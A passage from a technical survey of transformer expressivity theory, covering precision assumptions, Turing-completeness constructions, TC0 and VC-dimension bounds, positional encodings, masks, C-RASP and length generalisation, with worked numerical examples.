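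Precision "on the order of log n" can also involve a large constant factor. The proof uses the encoding (√(1/i), √(1 − 1/i)) for position i, which keeps the width of the vectors constant. With N positions, this encoding needs at least 5 log N bits after the binary point to distinguish neighbouring positions. For 1,000 positions that is 50 bits, about twice the 24 significant bits of single precision.

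## Checking the precision assumption: unlimited precision

Unlimited precision adds less expressive power than one might expect. A transformer that writes intermediate tokens before answering needs only enough bits to keep track of its steps. One that answers immediately stays inside TC0 even if its numbers have n² or n¹⁰ bits, where n is the input length. With exact real weights, it can compute some functions that no algorithm can, but still not every function.

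### Simulating a Turing machine with attention

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which state it enters, and which way the head moves. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that a transformer can simulate any such machine, and their 2021 paper gives the full construction.

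The transformer writes one output vector per machine step, containing the state, the symbol under the head and the last move. It never writes out the tape. Instead, it works out the contents of the one cell it needs next, using three decoder layers:

1. A feed-forward network applies the rule, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the move.
2. An attention head gives every step a score of zero and so averages all the moves so far, with +1 for right and −1 for left. After i + 1 moves, the average is c/(i + 1), where c is the cell the machine has just moved to.
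3. A second attention head finds the most recent step at which the machine was at cell c and copies the symbol it wrote there.

The third layer is difficult because the model has the fraction c/(i + 1) and not c itself. The positional terms 1/(i + 1) and 1/(i + 1)² solve this. They let the layer compute, as an ordinary dot product,

(c − c_j + 1/(3(i + 1)(j + 1))) / ((i + 1)(j + 1)),

where c_j is the machine's cell at step j. The score is minus the absolute value of this number, so hard attention picks the step where the number is closest to zero. If c_j equals c, only the small last term is left, and it is smallest for the latest step.

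For example, suppose the machine starts at cell 0 and moves right, right, left, right, left. It is now at cell 1, and the model needs the symbol there.

| Step j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute value of the dot product | 0.213 | 0.0033 | 0.065 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |

The machine was at cell 1 in steps 1 and 3. Step 3 has the smallest value, so the model copies the symbol written then. If the machine had just reached a new cell, the smallest value would be at step 4, the latest one. The head moves at every step, so it can't have been at the same cell one step earlier, and the model can take this result to mean that the cell is blank. While the machine is still reading its input, the model fetches the symbols from the encoder instead.

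### What the precision is for

The model's power comes mostly from its output tokens, because each forward pass simulates only one machine step. Without them, the model has a single pass, and Chiang (2024) proved in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that a transformer with average hard attention then recognises only languages in TC0, even with exact fractions. The number of tokens also limits the model's power. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, average hard attention decoders with logarithmic precision and a number of output tokens proportional to n recognise only languages that a Turing machine can decide in time of order n².

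Hard attention uses the positional terms to retrieve the right step, and precision only has to be high enough to distinguish the steps. Pérez and colleagues note that simulating T steps takes about log T bits, but the constant factor matters in practice. After a million steps, the scores of two recent visits to the same cell can differ by only about 10⁻³⁰, so exact scores need around 100 bits after the binary point, although 20 bits are enough to number the steps. The theorem assumes unlimited precision because a Turing machine may run for any number of steps.

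An older proof for recurrent neural networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, depends much more on precision. In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag stored the machine's whole memory in the digits of single numbers. They wrote each 1 as the base-4 digit 3 and each 0 as the digit 1, so the string 100110 became 0.311331 in base 4. Multiplying this number by 4, subtracting 2 and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 gives the first bit. Each base-4 digit takes two bits, so a memory of 1,000 bits needs a number with 2,000 bits. The transformer keeps its memory in the output tokens, so its numbers can be much shorter.

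With fixed precision, the transformer proof fails because a positional encoding can take only finitely many values. Pérez and colleagues point out that adding the encoding then has the same effect as enlarging the alphabet. In their model, a transformer without positional encodings gives the same output for any two strings with the same proportions of each letter, such as *aabb* and *aaabbb*. They conclude that fixed precision rules out Turing completeness. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that keep a fixed number of decimal digits in every parameter and calculation.

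### Softmax models need counters instead

Softmax cannot easily do the lookup in the third layer. In the example, the best score is −0.0008 and the next best is −0.0033, so softmax would give the two steps almost equal weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the lookup by simulating a different machine.

A counter machine has a finite set of rules and, instead of a tape, a few counters that hold whole numbers. It can add or subtract fixed amounts and test whether a counter is zero. Given enough time, such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can. They suit softmax attention because a counter's value does not depend on the order of past additions and subtractions. If the model has written "add one" 5,000 times and "subtract one" 4,999 times, the counter holds 1. Softmax attention can compare the two totals by averaging, much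 as it computes MAJORITY, without singling out any past step.

Counting alone loses the order of the input. Jiang and colleagues prove that without positional encodings, their construction covers every recursively enumerable language in which the order of letters is irrelevant, including all those over a one-letter alphabet. The construction cannot recognise palindromes. They then add relative positional encodings, which raise the attention score between certain pairs of positions. This lets the model convert the input into a number that the counter machine can use, so the construction covers all recursively enumerable languages.

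The construction also multiplies the attention scores by log n and allows feed-forward units whose output jumps from 0 to 1, a jump that ReLU networks can only approximate. Limited precision is enough at any given length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the construction as a result for logarithmic precision. This length must include the generated tokens, because the counters can grow with every step.

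Counter machines are very slow. A counter needs values up to about a million to store a tape of 20 binary cells, and the machine can change them only by fixed amounts at each step. The theorem therefore shows what softmax models can compute eventually, but not what they can compute with a realistic number of tokens.

### Polynomially many bits in a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal's TC0 bound for models that answer immediately assumes logarithmic precision, which leaves open whether more bits would let these models compute functions outside TC0. Chiang shows that the bound still holds with polynomially many bits.

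His first theorem covers average hard attention with exact fractions, rational weights and no layer normalisation. When a model adds n fractions, their common denominator can be as long as all their denominators together, so each layer can make the numbers about n times longer. With 100 tokens, 10-bit positional encodings and three layers, the numbers can reach around 10 × 100³, or ten million, bits. The length is still polynomial in n because the number of layers is fixed, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide whole numbers with polynomially many bits.

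A single fraction can still store the whole input string, as in the earlier example with prime denominators. But in Chiang's model, only an ordinary feed-forward network can read the fraction, and such a network cannot extract arbitrary information from it.

Chiang's second theorem covers softmax attention in floating point. The proof for logarithmic precision adds numbers by rewriting them with the smallest exponent. That fails here because an exponent with 1,000 bits can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make the rewritten numbers far too long. He instead groups numbers whose exponents are close together. With 8-bit numbers and 1,000 terms, two terms share a group if their exponents differ by less than 26. A circuit adds each group exactly. The group with the largest total then determines the rounded result, unless that total lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that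 case, the sign of the second-largest total determines which way to round. The theorem assumes that the model rounds each sum once, at the end.

The third theorem assumes a margin instead of limiting precision. Suppose an exact softmax transformer outputs more than ε for every string in a language and less than −ε for every other string. If ε shrinks no faster than 2^(−n^k) for some fixed k, where n is the string length, the language is in TC0. For n = 100 and k = 2, the margin can be as small as about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. MAJORITY, with a margin of 1/(2n), easily satisfies this condition. This theorem is often easier to apply than the others because it doesn't depend on a rounding rule, but its proof requires bounded activations and, if the model uses layer normalisation, a positive constant in the normalisation's denominator.

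These theorems rule out extra precision as a way to solve harder problems in one pass. For example, evaluating Boolean formulas such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) is complete for NC1, like the cup problem. If TC0 and NC1 differ, none of these models can evaluate formulas of every length, even with n¹⁰ bits per number. Chiang acknowledges that such precision is far beyond anything practical.

### A weight that no computer can calculate

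With exact real numbers, a single weight can hold an infinite amount of information. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen computer program eventually halts. A computer can approach Ω from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the probability of each one that halts. But it cannot compute how close the total is to Ω, because programs that are still running may halt later.

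For example, no algorithm can decide the language of bit strings in which the fraction of ones is less than Ω, but a one-layer transformer recognises it in almost the same way as it recognises MAJORITY. It averages the bits, subtracts the average from Ω, and accepts if the result is positive.

If Ω began 0.415, a string of 100 bits would be in the language exactly when it had at most 41 ones, which a small threshold circuit can check. As with the halting language earlier, a correct circuit exists for every length but no algorithm can construct the circuits for all lengths, so the language is in non-uniform TC0 but not in uniform TC0. Rounding Ω to any finite number of bits gives a different, decidable language.

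This example also shows that Chiang's margin theorem must assume weights whose digits a uniform circuit can compute, such as rational weights. The distance between Ω and any fraction with denominator n is at least some constant times 2^(−n), so the model satisfies the margin condition, but its language is undecidable and so cannot be in uniform TC0. With arbitrary real weights, the same proof gives only non-uniform TC0.

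A positional encoding can also contain uncomputable information, but here all of it is in one weight, and the model needs no encoding.

### VC dimension

Even with real-valued weights, a transformer cannot compute everything. Dooley and colleagues prove this with VC dimension, which measures how many ways a family of models can classify inputs. Here, the family is one architecture with every parameter setting. It shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them "accept" or "reject", some parameter setting produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

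A model with finitely many real-valued parameters can have an infinite VC dimension. The rule "accept x if x > θ" has one parameter, θ, and a VC dimension of 1. It shatters any single number, since a low θ accepts it and a high θ rejects it, but it cannot shatter two numbers, because no θ accepts the smaller and rejects the larger. The rule "accept x if sin(θx) > 0" also has one parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite. The sine changes sign infinitely often, so a suitable θ can produce any labelling of suitably chosen points.

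Dooley and colleagues prove that a softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers, heads and dimensions has a VC dimension of at most order n⁴ on inputs of length n. They do this by counting regions in the space of possible parameter settings. Given m inputs, each one divides the space into settings where the transformer accepts it and settings where the transformer rejects it. The boundaries for all m inputs together cut the space into regions, and the m answers stay the same throughout each region. Shattering the inputs takes at least 2^m regions, so a limit on the number of regions also limits m.

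The proof gets this limit in four steps:

1. Each ReLU either outputs zero or leaves its input unchanged. Treating these cases separately leaves only smooth functions.
2. New variables replace the attention scores, divisions and square roots. The equations then contain only polynomials and exponentials of linear expressions.
3. A theorem by Khovanskii limits how many separate pieces the solutions of such equations can form. If there are q exponentials, the logarithm of that number grows roughly as q². Each attention head has one exponential for each pair of positions, so q is of order n², and q² is of order n⁴.
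4. A 1997 theorem by Karpinski and Macintyre converts the limit on pieces into a limit on VC dimension.

The result does not depend on masking, residual connections or the placement of layer normalisation. It may be far from tight, because the best known lower bound is only of order n.

Average hard attention is much more limited by this measure. Dooley and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Yang, Srebro and Li showing that its VC dimension grows at most logarithmically with n. Hard attention does not use the exponentials that produce the n⁴ in the softmax bound.

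### A function on six symbols that no transformer computes

A function is symmetric if its output depends only on how many times each symbol occurs. For strings of length 100, there are 101 possible combinations of counts with two symbols and 96,560,646 with six. A symmetric function can accept or reject each combination independently, so the family of all symmetric functions shatters a set containing one string for each combination.

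For six symbols, the number of combinations grows as n⁵/120. This eventually exceeds any constant times n⁴, so at every large enough length there is a symmetric function that a given architecture cannot compute. Since the possible architectures can be listed one by one, we can choose a different length for each and combine these functions into one symmetric language that none of the architectures recognises. With five symbols, the number grows only as n⁴/24, so the argument is inconclusive. For average hard attention, two symbols are enough, because n + 1 combinations eventually exceed any constant times log n.

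The proof does not give a usable estimate of the length at which failure begins. At n = 1,000, there are about 8.5 trillion combinations and n⁴ is one trillion, but the bound also contains an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

The positional encoding must also be chosen before the function. It may vary with the input length in any way, even an uncomputable one. If it can be tailored to each function, its entries become additional parameters, the same calculation gives n⁶ instead of n⁴, and the argument then requires eight symbols. Tailoring makes a difference. Dooley and colleagues construct a single transformer that computes any symmetric function of bits when given a suitable encoding for each function and length.

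The argument shows that such a function exists but doesn't identify one. Finding a natural example over a fixed alphabet may be very hard. According to Dooley and colleagues, Chen, Peng and Wu showed that transformers can simulate a type of constant-depth circuit that researchers can prove very little about. A strong enough impossibility result for transformers would therefore also be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

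We do have a concrete example when the input can contain real numbers. Suppose the first input is a number x between 0 and 1, and the task is to output its b-th binary digit. As x goes from 0 to 1, the third digit equals 1 on four separate intervals, and the b-th digit equals 1 on 2^(b−1) intervals. Dooley and colleagues show that the values of x that a transformer accepts can form at most about 2^(C·n⁴) intervals, where C depends on the model. The transformer therefore can't read digits much beyond the n⁴-th, even though its numbers have infinitely many digits.

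These limits do not cover models that round, and some of the constructions by Svete and colleagues depend on rounding. Dooley and colleagues reply that trained models usually keep most of their accuracy at reduced precision, which suggests that they do not rely on rounding in this way. This is reasonable evidence about current models, but it does not prove that the theorem applies to them.

### Counting bits or counting numbers

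Another way to prove limits is to count how much information attention can carry from one part of the input to another. Peng and co-authors used such communication arguments for single-layer transformers in 2024, and Chen, Peng and Wu extended them to several layers the same year. The usual measure is the number of heads times the dimension of each head times the number of bits per number. With 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, that is 65,536 bits.

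To see when this becomes a limit, suppose a one-layer model reads n bits, an index k and then a blank token, where it must output the k-th bit. The n bits affect each head's weighted average only through 129 numbers, of which 128 are the weighted sum of their value vectors and one is the sum of their exponentiated attention scores. The query at the blank token is always the same, so these numbers do not depend on k.

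The n bits can therefore influence the answer only through 32 × 129 numbers of 16 bits, or 66,048 bits. If the model answered correctly for every k, those numbers would determine the whole string. They cannot distinguish all strings of length n once n exceeds 66,048, so the model must then get some answers wrong. If it keeps its running sums in 32 bits, the limit doubles. If each entry is a number between 1 and n instead of a bit, n entries contain n log₂ n bits, and the 16-bit limit falls to about 5,300 entries.

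This calculation applies only to one layer. In a second layer, the tokens after the string can have queries that depend on k, so the 66,048 bits no longer contain all the information about the string that is available to the model. A language model with 32 heads of this size usually has dozens of layers, so the calculation sets no limit on it.

Counting bits also gives no limit with infinite precision, because a single real number can store all n bits. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) counts numbers instead. In the example, 32 × 129 = 4,128 real numbers summarise the string. The rest of the model is a formula with these 4,128 numbers as parameters, and its VC dimension is at most a polynomial in the number of parameters and arithmetic operations, however many digits the parameters have. To solve the task for every string, the formula would have to shatter all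 n indices, which requires a VC dimension of at least n. The paper concludes that a one-layer model cannot solve the similar task of following a pointer to another position if the sizes of its vectors and output network grow more slowly than every power of n.

In 2025, Kozachinskiy and co-authors developed this idea into split VC dimension, as Dooley and colleagues describe. Split VC dimension treats some input positions as parameters and the others as inputs, so it can measure the complexity of one trained model instead of a whole family of models.

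The one-layer result depends on where the model computes its answer. One layer is enough if the index k is the last token and the model answers there. Dooley and colleagues give position j a score proportional to 4kj − 2j², which is highest at j = k. For k = 3, the first four positions score 10, 16, 18 and 16. Because the query depends on k, the model doesn't need a fixed summary of the string that works for every index.

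For models with several layers, Dooley and colleagues prove that the split VC dimension is at most of order n⁶. This bound does not rule out any language over a finite alphabet, because the split VC dimension of such a language is at most n times the logarithm of the alphabet's size.

Counting bits gives a much stronger result for recurrent models, which must compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) studies the task of returning a chosen bit from a string of n bits, with that bit flipped if the string has an odd number of ones. He proves that a purely recurrent model of the Gated DeltaNet type needs a state of at least n − 1 bits, however many layers it has or tokens it writes. A model with 65,536 bits of state must therefore fail once n exceeds 65,537. A transformer avoids this limit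 because it can attend to the string again each time it writes a token.

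## Checking positional encodings and masks

Attention computes scores from vectors and adds up values, and neither step depends on where the vectors are in the string. Information about order therefore has to come from the mask, the positional encoding or, less obviously, the tie-breaking rule. Changing any of these can change a theorem's conclusion, even when attention type and precision stay the same.

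### Without a mask or an encoding, only counts matter

Take a softmax transformer with neither a mask nor an encoding that computes its answer at an end marker. Before the first layer, all positions with the same symbol have the same vector. If symbol σ occurs n_σ times and has the vector x_σ, the attention output at a position with vector x is

Σ n_σ · e^(s(x, x_σ)) · v(x_σ) / Σ n_σ · e^(s(x, x_σ)),

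where s is the score, v is the value, and both sums run over the symbols. The formula contains counts but no positions. After the layer, positions with the same symbol therefore still share a vector, which depends only on the counts. The same is true after every further layer, so the model gives the same answer for *aab*, *aba* and *baa*. The argument also covers average hard attention, where the sums include only the symbols with the highest score.

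There are two exceptions. Unique hard attention can detect order through its tie-breaking rule. In the earlier *abc* example, where *a* and *b* tie, the leftmost rule outputs 1 on *abc* but 0 on *bac*. Rounding after each addition can also make a sum depend on the order of its terms.

Models that respond only to symbol counts can still test polynomial inequalities in those counts. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that average hard attention with neither a mask nor a positional encoding recognises exactly the languages definable by Boolean combinations of such inequalities. One example is the set of strings in which the square of the number of *a*s exceeds the number of *b*s.

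Suppose a 12-token string consists of 3 *a*s, 8 *b*s and an end marker. Two layers of uniform attention are enough for this example.

1. The first layer gives every position the fraction of *a*s, 3/12, and the fraction of *b*s, 8/12.
2. A feed-forward network keeps the first fraction only at positions with an *a*, and the second only at the end marker.
3. The second layer averages again. The first average is 3 × (3/12)/12 = 9/144, and the second is (8/12)/12 = 8/144.
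4. The first is larger, so the model accepts.

Since attention is uniform throughout, softmax gives the same result as average hard attention.

For average hard attention, the theorem also rules out recognizing the set of even-length strings. Over a one-letter alphabet, the only count is the length n, and a polynomial in n is either always zero or eventually keeps the same sign. Any finite combination of polynomial inequalities in n therefore accepts all sufficiently long strings or rejects them all, whereas recognizing even length requires alternating between the two as n grows.

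Sälzer and colleagues use the same polynomials to show that no algorithm can decide whether a given two-layer model of this kind accepts at least one string. Such an algorithm could determine whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, a task known to be impossible for any algorithm.

### A causal mask restores order

With a causal mask, two positions that hold the same symbol can have different vectors, because they attend to different parts of the string. Suppose a head attends uniformly, with value 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Its output at the *b* is ½ in *ab*, where it averages over both symbols, and 0 in *ba*, where it attends only to the *b* itself. A later layer can pass this difference on to the end marker.

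A model can also use the mask to work out each token's position. If a start token has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, uniform attention at position i gives 1/i, counting the start token as position 1. Neighbouring values differ by only about 1/i², so the model needs enough precision to tell them apart.

Without a start token, this method can fail. In a string that starts with *aaaa*, a head with an ordinary causal mask averages identical vectors at each of the first four positions, so its output is the same at all four. According to Yang and colleagues, Bhattamishra and co-authors used this argument in 2020 to explain why softmax transformers failed on brackets nested to depth two, and other researchers found that adding a start token removed the problem.

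Even when a start token makes 1/i available, a feed-forward network with ReLU units cannot determine from it whether i is even for every i. The network computes a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, while the parity of i alternates infinitely often as 1/i approaches zero. Periodic encodings make parity easier to determine.

### What strict masking changes

The star-free theorem for unique hard attention assumes a strict mask, but standard transformers let each position attend to itself.

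Yang and colleagues prove that with non-strict masks and no positional encodings, unique hard attention recognises only the star-free languages that are stutter-invariant. A language is stutter-invariant if repeating a symbol next to itself never changes whether a string is in the language. One example is (*a*⁺*b*⁺)\*, in which blocks of one or more *a*s alternate with blocks of one or more *b*s. The language (*ab*)\* is not stutter-invariant, since it contains *ab* but not *aab*.

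Without positional encodings, a unique hard attention transformer can distinguish *ab* from *aab* with a strict mask but not with a non-strict one. With a non-strict mask, the first *a* in *aab* can attend only to itself, and the second can attend to two identical *a* vectors. Unique hard attention copies a single vector, so both positions get the same result. The *b* then has the same vectors to choose from as in *ab*, apart from a duplicate next to the original, so its result doesn't change either. This holds in every layer. With a strict mask, the first *a* has nothing to attend to while the second can attend to the first, so the model can distinguish the two positions.

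A start token does not help unique hard attention here, because the two *a*s still copy the same vector. Softmax attention can use a start token to distinguish them, because the token's share of the attention falls with each additional *a*. A strict mask gives softmax attention much the same ability without a start token. Only the first position has nothing to attend to, so a second layer can treat it as the start token and compute 1/(i − 1) at position i.

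### The ladder of encodings for unique hard attention

Yang and colleagues show exactly what several kinds of encoding add to unique hard attention with strict masks:

| Positional encoding | Languages recognised | Example of a language gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | Star-free | |
| Sines and cosines with rational frequencies | Regular languages in AC0 | Strings of even length |
| Any encoding with finitely many values | Those definable in temporal logic with arbitrary predicates of position | #*a*ᵐ#*b*ᵐ# |

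The regular languages are those that a finite automaton can recognise.

The proof for the star-free languages depends on a transformer having only finitely many possible vectors. A positional encoding with finitely many values keeps that number finite, so the same proof works once the logic has a predicate for each value. For example, a sinusoidal encoding that makes 1/3 of a turn per position cycles through three points on a circle, one for each remainder when position i is divided by 3. Temporal logic with such remainder tests defines exactly the regular languages in AC0.

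The model needs the sinusoid to recognize strings of even length over the single letter *a*. Without an encoding, position 1 has nothing to attend to in the first layer, while every later position attends to an *a*, so all positions from 2 on get the same vector. After the second layer, all positions from 3 on share a vector, and each further layer moves the start of this shared run one position later. A ten-layer model therefore gives the same answer for 11 *a*s as for 12.

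Now add the encoding cos(πi):

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | a | a | a |
| cos(πi) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The model accepts if this coordinate is positive at the last position, which requires no attention. The model still can't recognize PARITY, because that depends on whether the number of ones is odd, and the sinusoid only indicates whether a position number is odd.

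This result requires rational frequencies. The original transformer's sinusoids never repeat exactly, because they advance by angles such as one radian per position, which is an irrational fraction of a full turn.

Predicates of position can also depend on the length of the string. Suppose a predicate Mid is true only at the middle position of an odd-length string. A formula can then check that the first, middle and last symbols are #, with only *a*s between the first two #s and only *b*s between the last two. The string #*aa*#*bb*# passes because its middle symbol, the fourth of seven, is #. The formula defines the set of strings of this form with equally many *a*s and *b*s, which no finite automaton can recognise.

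For encodings with infinitely many values, the exact class is less clear. According to Yang and colleagues, Barceló and co-authors showed in 2024 that unique hard attention without a mask can recognise every language in the table's last row, given a suitable encoding of this kind. The upper bound is still AC0.

A mask remains useful when the encoding has finitely many values, because two positions in a long enough string then have the same encoding. Without a mask, softmax and average hard attention cannot detect a swap of the symbols at those positions, for the same reason that they cannot detect reordering without an encoding. They therefore cannot recognise #*a*\*#*b*\*#, which unique hard attention with a strict mask can recognise without an encoding.

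### Encodings that contain the answer

The predicate Mid is easy to compute. But if a theorem allows any encoding, the encoding can do most of the work.

In the transformer that Dooley and colleagues built for symmetric functions of bits, the weights are fixed and only the positional encoding changes from one function or length to another.

The construction adapts a transformer for PARITY by Chiang and Cholak. That transformer finds the position whose number equals the number of ones, then reads (−1)^i there. Dooley and colleagues replace (−1)^i with the desired answer for i ones. The encoding then works as an answer table, and attention only has to look up the right entry. For strings of length five, two such tables are:

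| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The number of ones is odd" | + | − | + | − | + |
| "The number of ones is prime" | − | + | + | − | + |

The string 10110 has three ones, so the model reads the entry at position 3, which is positive in both tables. The string 11000 has two ones, so the model rejects it with the first table and accepts it with the second, even though the weights are the same.

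The table of positional encodings may have to change with the input length n. Three ones are a majority in a string of five bits but not in a string of seven, so for MAJORITY the entry at position 3 has to depend on n. An ordinary decoder cannot use such an encoding, because it processes each token before the final length of the text is fixed.

The table for the halting language described earlier does not have to change, because over a one-letter alphabet the last position's number equals the string's length.

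A reader can tell whether an encoding contains the answer by checking whether it was fixed before the task was chosen. Sinusoidal and rotary encodings pass this test because their formulas do not depend on the task. If a proof uses a new encoding for each language, it shows what the transformer can do with that encoding's help, and the encoding needs as much scrutiny as the weights. Learned encodings are harder to judge because training can store task-specific information in them, up to the longest position seen in training.

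### C-RASP, a language for counting

With softmax or average hard attention, a causal mask lets a model count how many positions so far meet a condition. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) define C-RASP, a small programming language based on this kind of counting. Every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer that has a causal mask, a start token and no positional encoding, and that works at every input length.

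At each step, a C-RASP program computes either a truth value or a whole number for every position. It can test the symbol at a position, combine truth values, add, subtract and compare numbers, and count the positions up to the current one where a condition holds. The program accepts the input if the truth value at the last position is true.

This program recognises balanced brackets:

1. Count the opening brackets so far.
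2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Mark a violation wherever there are more closing than opening brackets.
4. Count the violations so far.
5. Accept if there are no violations and the two bracket counts are equal.

Here it is on the string)( :

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
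| Violation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening brackets as the transformer stores them | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 |

The two bracket counts are equal at the end, but there was a violation at position 3, so the program rejects.

The last row shows how the compiled transformer represents a count. Uniform attention computes averages, so at position i it divides the count by i + 1, which includes the start token. Other constructions use special encodings to undo this division. Yang and Chiang leave it in place because counts at the same position share a denominator, so comparing the fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts.

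The transformer still has to turn a difference as small as 1/(i + 1) into a definite yes or no. It does this with layer normalisation, which can fully magnify the difference at every length only if ε is zero.

A program needs at most as many transformer blocks as the depth to which its counts are nested. The bracket program counts violations, which depend on other counts, so two blocks are enough. Every head attends uniformly, so the score gap that makes hard attention difficult to imitate is irrelevant, and the same construction works for average hard attention. It also works with non-strict masking, because a program can subtract the current position's contribution from a count.

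C-RASP programs can also recognise strings of *a*s, then *b*s, then *c*s in equal numbers, and can check whether given symbols occur in a given order with gaps allowed. Yang and Chiang suspect, but do not prove, that C-RASP cannot check whether a string contains two *a*s in a row. Unique hard attention with a strict mask can check this but cannot recognise balanced brackets. If they are right, each model can recognise languages that the other cannot.

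C-RASP is a lower bound, so a softmax transformer may still be able to do a task that has no C-RASP program. One example is the earlier comparison between the number of *b*s and the square of the number of *a*s. Sälzer and colleagues prove that C-RASP can express only linear comparisons of symbol counts, such as "more *a*s than twice the number of *b*s", but two layers of uniform attention can make the comparison with the square.

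At fixed precision, C-RASP is also an upper bound. Yang and Chiang translate every fixed-precision softmax transformer with a causal mask and no positional encoding into a C-RASP program. If the model has periodic sinusoidal encodings, the program must also test positions modulo a constant.

### When a solution should carry over to longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask when a model trained on short inputs also works on long ones. They analyse idealised training for causal transformers with no positional encodings or with learned absolute encodings, which assign a separate trained vector to each position.

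For each context length n, their idealised learner chooses one transformer that gives the right output on all inputs up to length n/2, wherever they start in the context window. Among the transformers that do this, it chooses one with close to the minimum complexity. The complexity measure includes the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention scores that come purely from pairs of positions.

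For a context of 200 tokens, the learner is trained on inputs of up to 100 tokens placed anywhere in the window. Every position's vector therefore appears in training, but positions 1 and 150 never appear in the same input. Without the penalty, a model could fit the data perfectly and still have a large, accidental attention score between these positions, which would cause errors on longer inputs.

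The main theorem says that the learner eventually generalises from length n/2 to length n, while its complexity stays bounded, exactly when a single "Limit Transformer" can compute the task at all lengths. This is a mathematical object that nobody trains. It may use positional information in only two ways:

- **Periodic encodings**, which repeat after a fixed number of positions.
- **Local position scores**, which depend only on the distance between two positions and are zero beyond some fixed distance.

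The proof works because a bound on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite input length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

C-RASP makes the condition easier to check. The length-generalisation guarantee depends on which positional operations a program needs:

| Task | Positional operation needed | Models covered by the guarantee |
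|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | None | No encoding or absolute encodings |
| Contains *ab* with nothing in between | Look at the previous position | Absolute encodings |
| Even length | Position modulo 2 | Absolute encodings |

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) makes the same distinction for an extended language, C\*-RASP. Programs without local position relations or offsets generalise even without positional encodings, but the proof for other programs requires absolute encodings. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the vocabulary can also grow during training in the learning models behind these guarantees.

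Whether a task has a C-RASP program with positional operations is a finer test than whether it is in TC0. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that the tasks used to test the framework are all in TC0, yet trained models generalised on some and failed on others, in line with whether such a program existed.

However, the guarantee applies only once n is large enough, and the theorem does not specify a threshold. Ordinary training does not minimise this measure of complexity, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation tends to keep the penalty on position scores bounded in wide models. Their transformers also multiply attention scores by log n, have no layer normalisation, and may use units that jump from 0 to 1. The absence of a C-RASP program is weaker evidence than a proof that no Limit Transformer exists. Sälzer and colleagues found that models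 could learn some of the polynomial comparisons that C-RASP cannot express.

### What is proved for rotary encodings

Most current language models use rotary encodings (RoPE), which the length-generalisation theorem does not cover. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, without adding anything to the token vectors. If a pair rotates by θ per position, the angle between a query at position i and a key at position j changes by θ(i − j), so the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

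Some constructions work unchanged with rotary encodings. C-RASP needs only uniform attention, which a head can produce by setting its queries and keys to zero. Rotating a zero vector has no effect, so a model with rotary encodings can also run every C-RASP program.

In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) study what rotation adds to softmax transformers with fixed precision and a strict causal mask. They find that the effect depends on whether the rotations repeat.

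If the rotations are periodic, the model recognises exactly the languages definable with the "past" operator and tests of position modulo a constant. To test position modulo 2, the model rotates a pair of coordinates by half a turn per position. A head compares the rotation at the current position with the rotation at the start token, and the two match at every even distance from the start token. Periodic sinusoidal encodings give the same class of languages.

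| Strings that... | Softmax, no encoding | Softmax, periodic RoPE | Rightmost unique hard, no encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| start with *a* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| have even length | No | Yes | No |
| repeat *ab* any number of times | No | Yes | Yes |
| contain *ab* with nothing in between (three or more letters) | No | No | Yes |
| contain an odd number of ones | No | No | No |

All columns assume a strict causal mask, and the softmax columns assume fixed precision.

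The row for even length also shows why the star-free bound that Nowak and colleagues proved for floating-point softmax does not directly extend to models with positional encodings. Their proof assumes that each symbol has the same effect wherever it occurs, which is no longer true when the symbol's vector depends on its position.

Rational angles don't guarantee that rotations repeat on a real machine. With a fixed number of bits, the position number eventually becomes too large to store, and the computed angles may stop repeating. Jerad and colleagues avoid this with a table of rotations and a counter that returns to zero after each period.

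Conventional RoPE does not repeat even in exact arithmetic, because its fastest pair of coordinates rotates by one radian per position. Jerad and colleagues show that it can instead let position i attend to the token exactly k positions back, up to some maximum length. A head with a single frequency of g radians per position can give position j the score C·cos(g(i − k − j)), which is highest at j = i − k.

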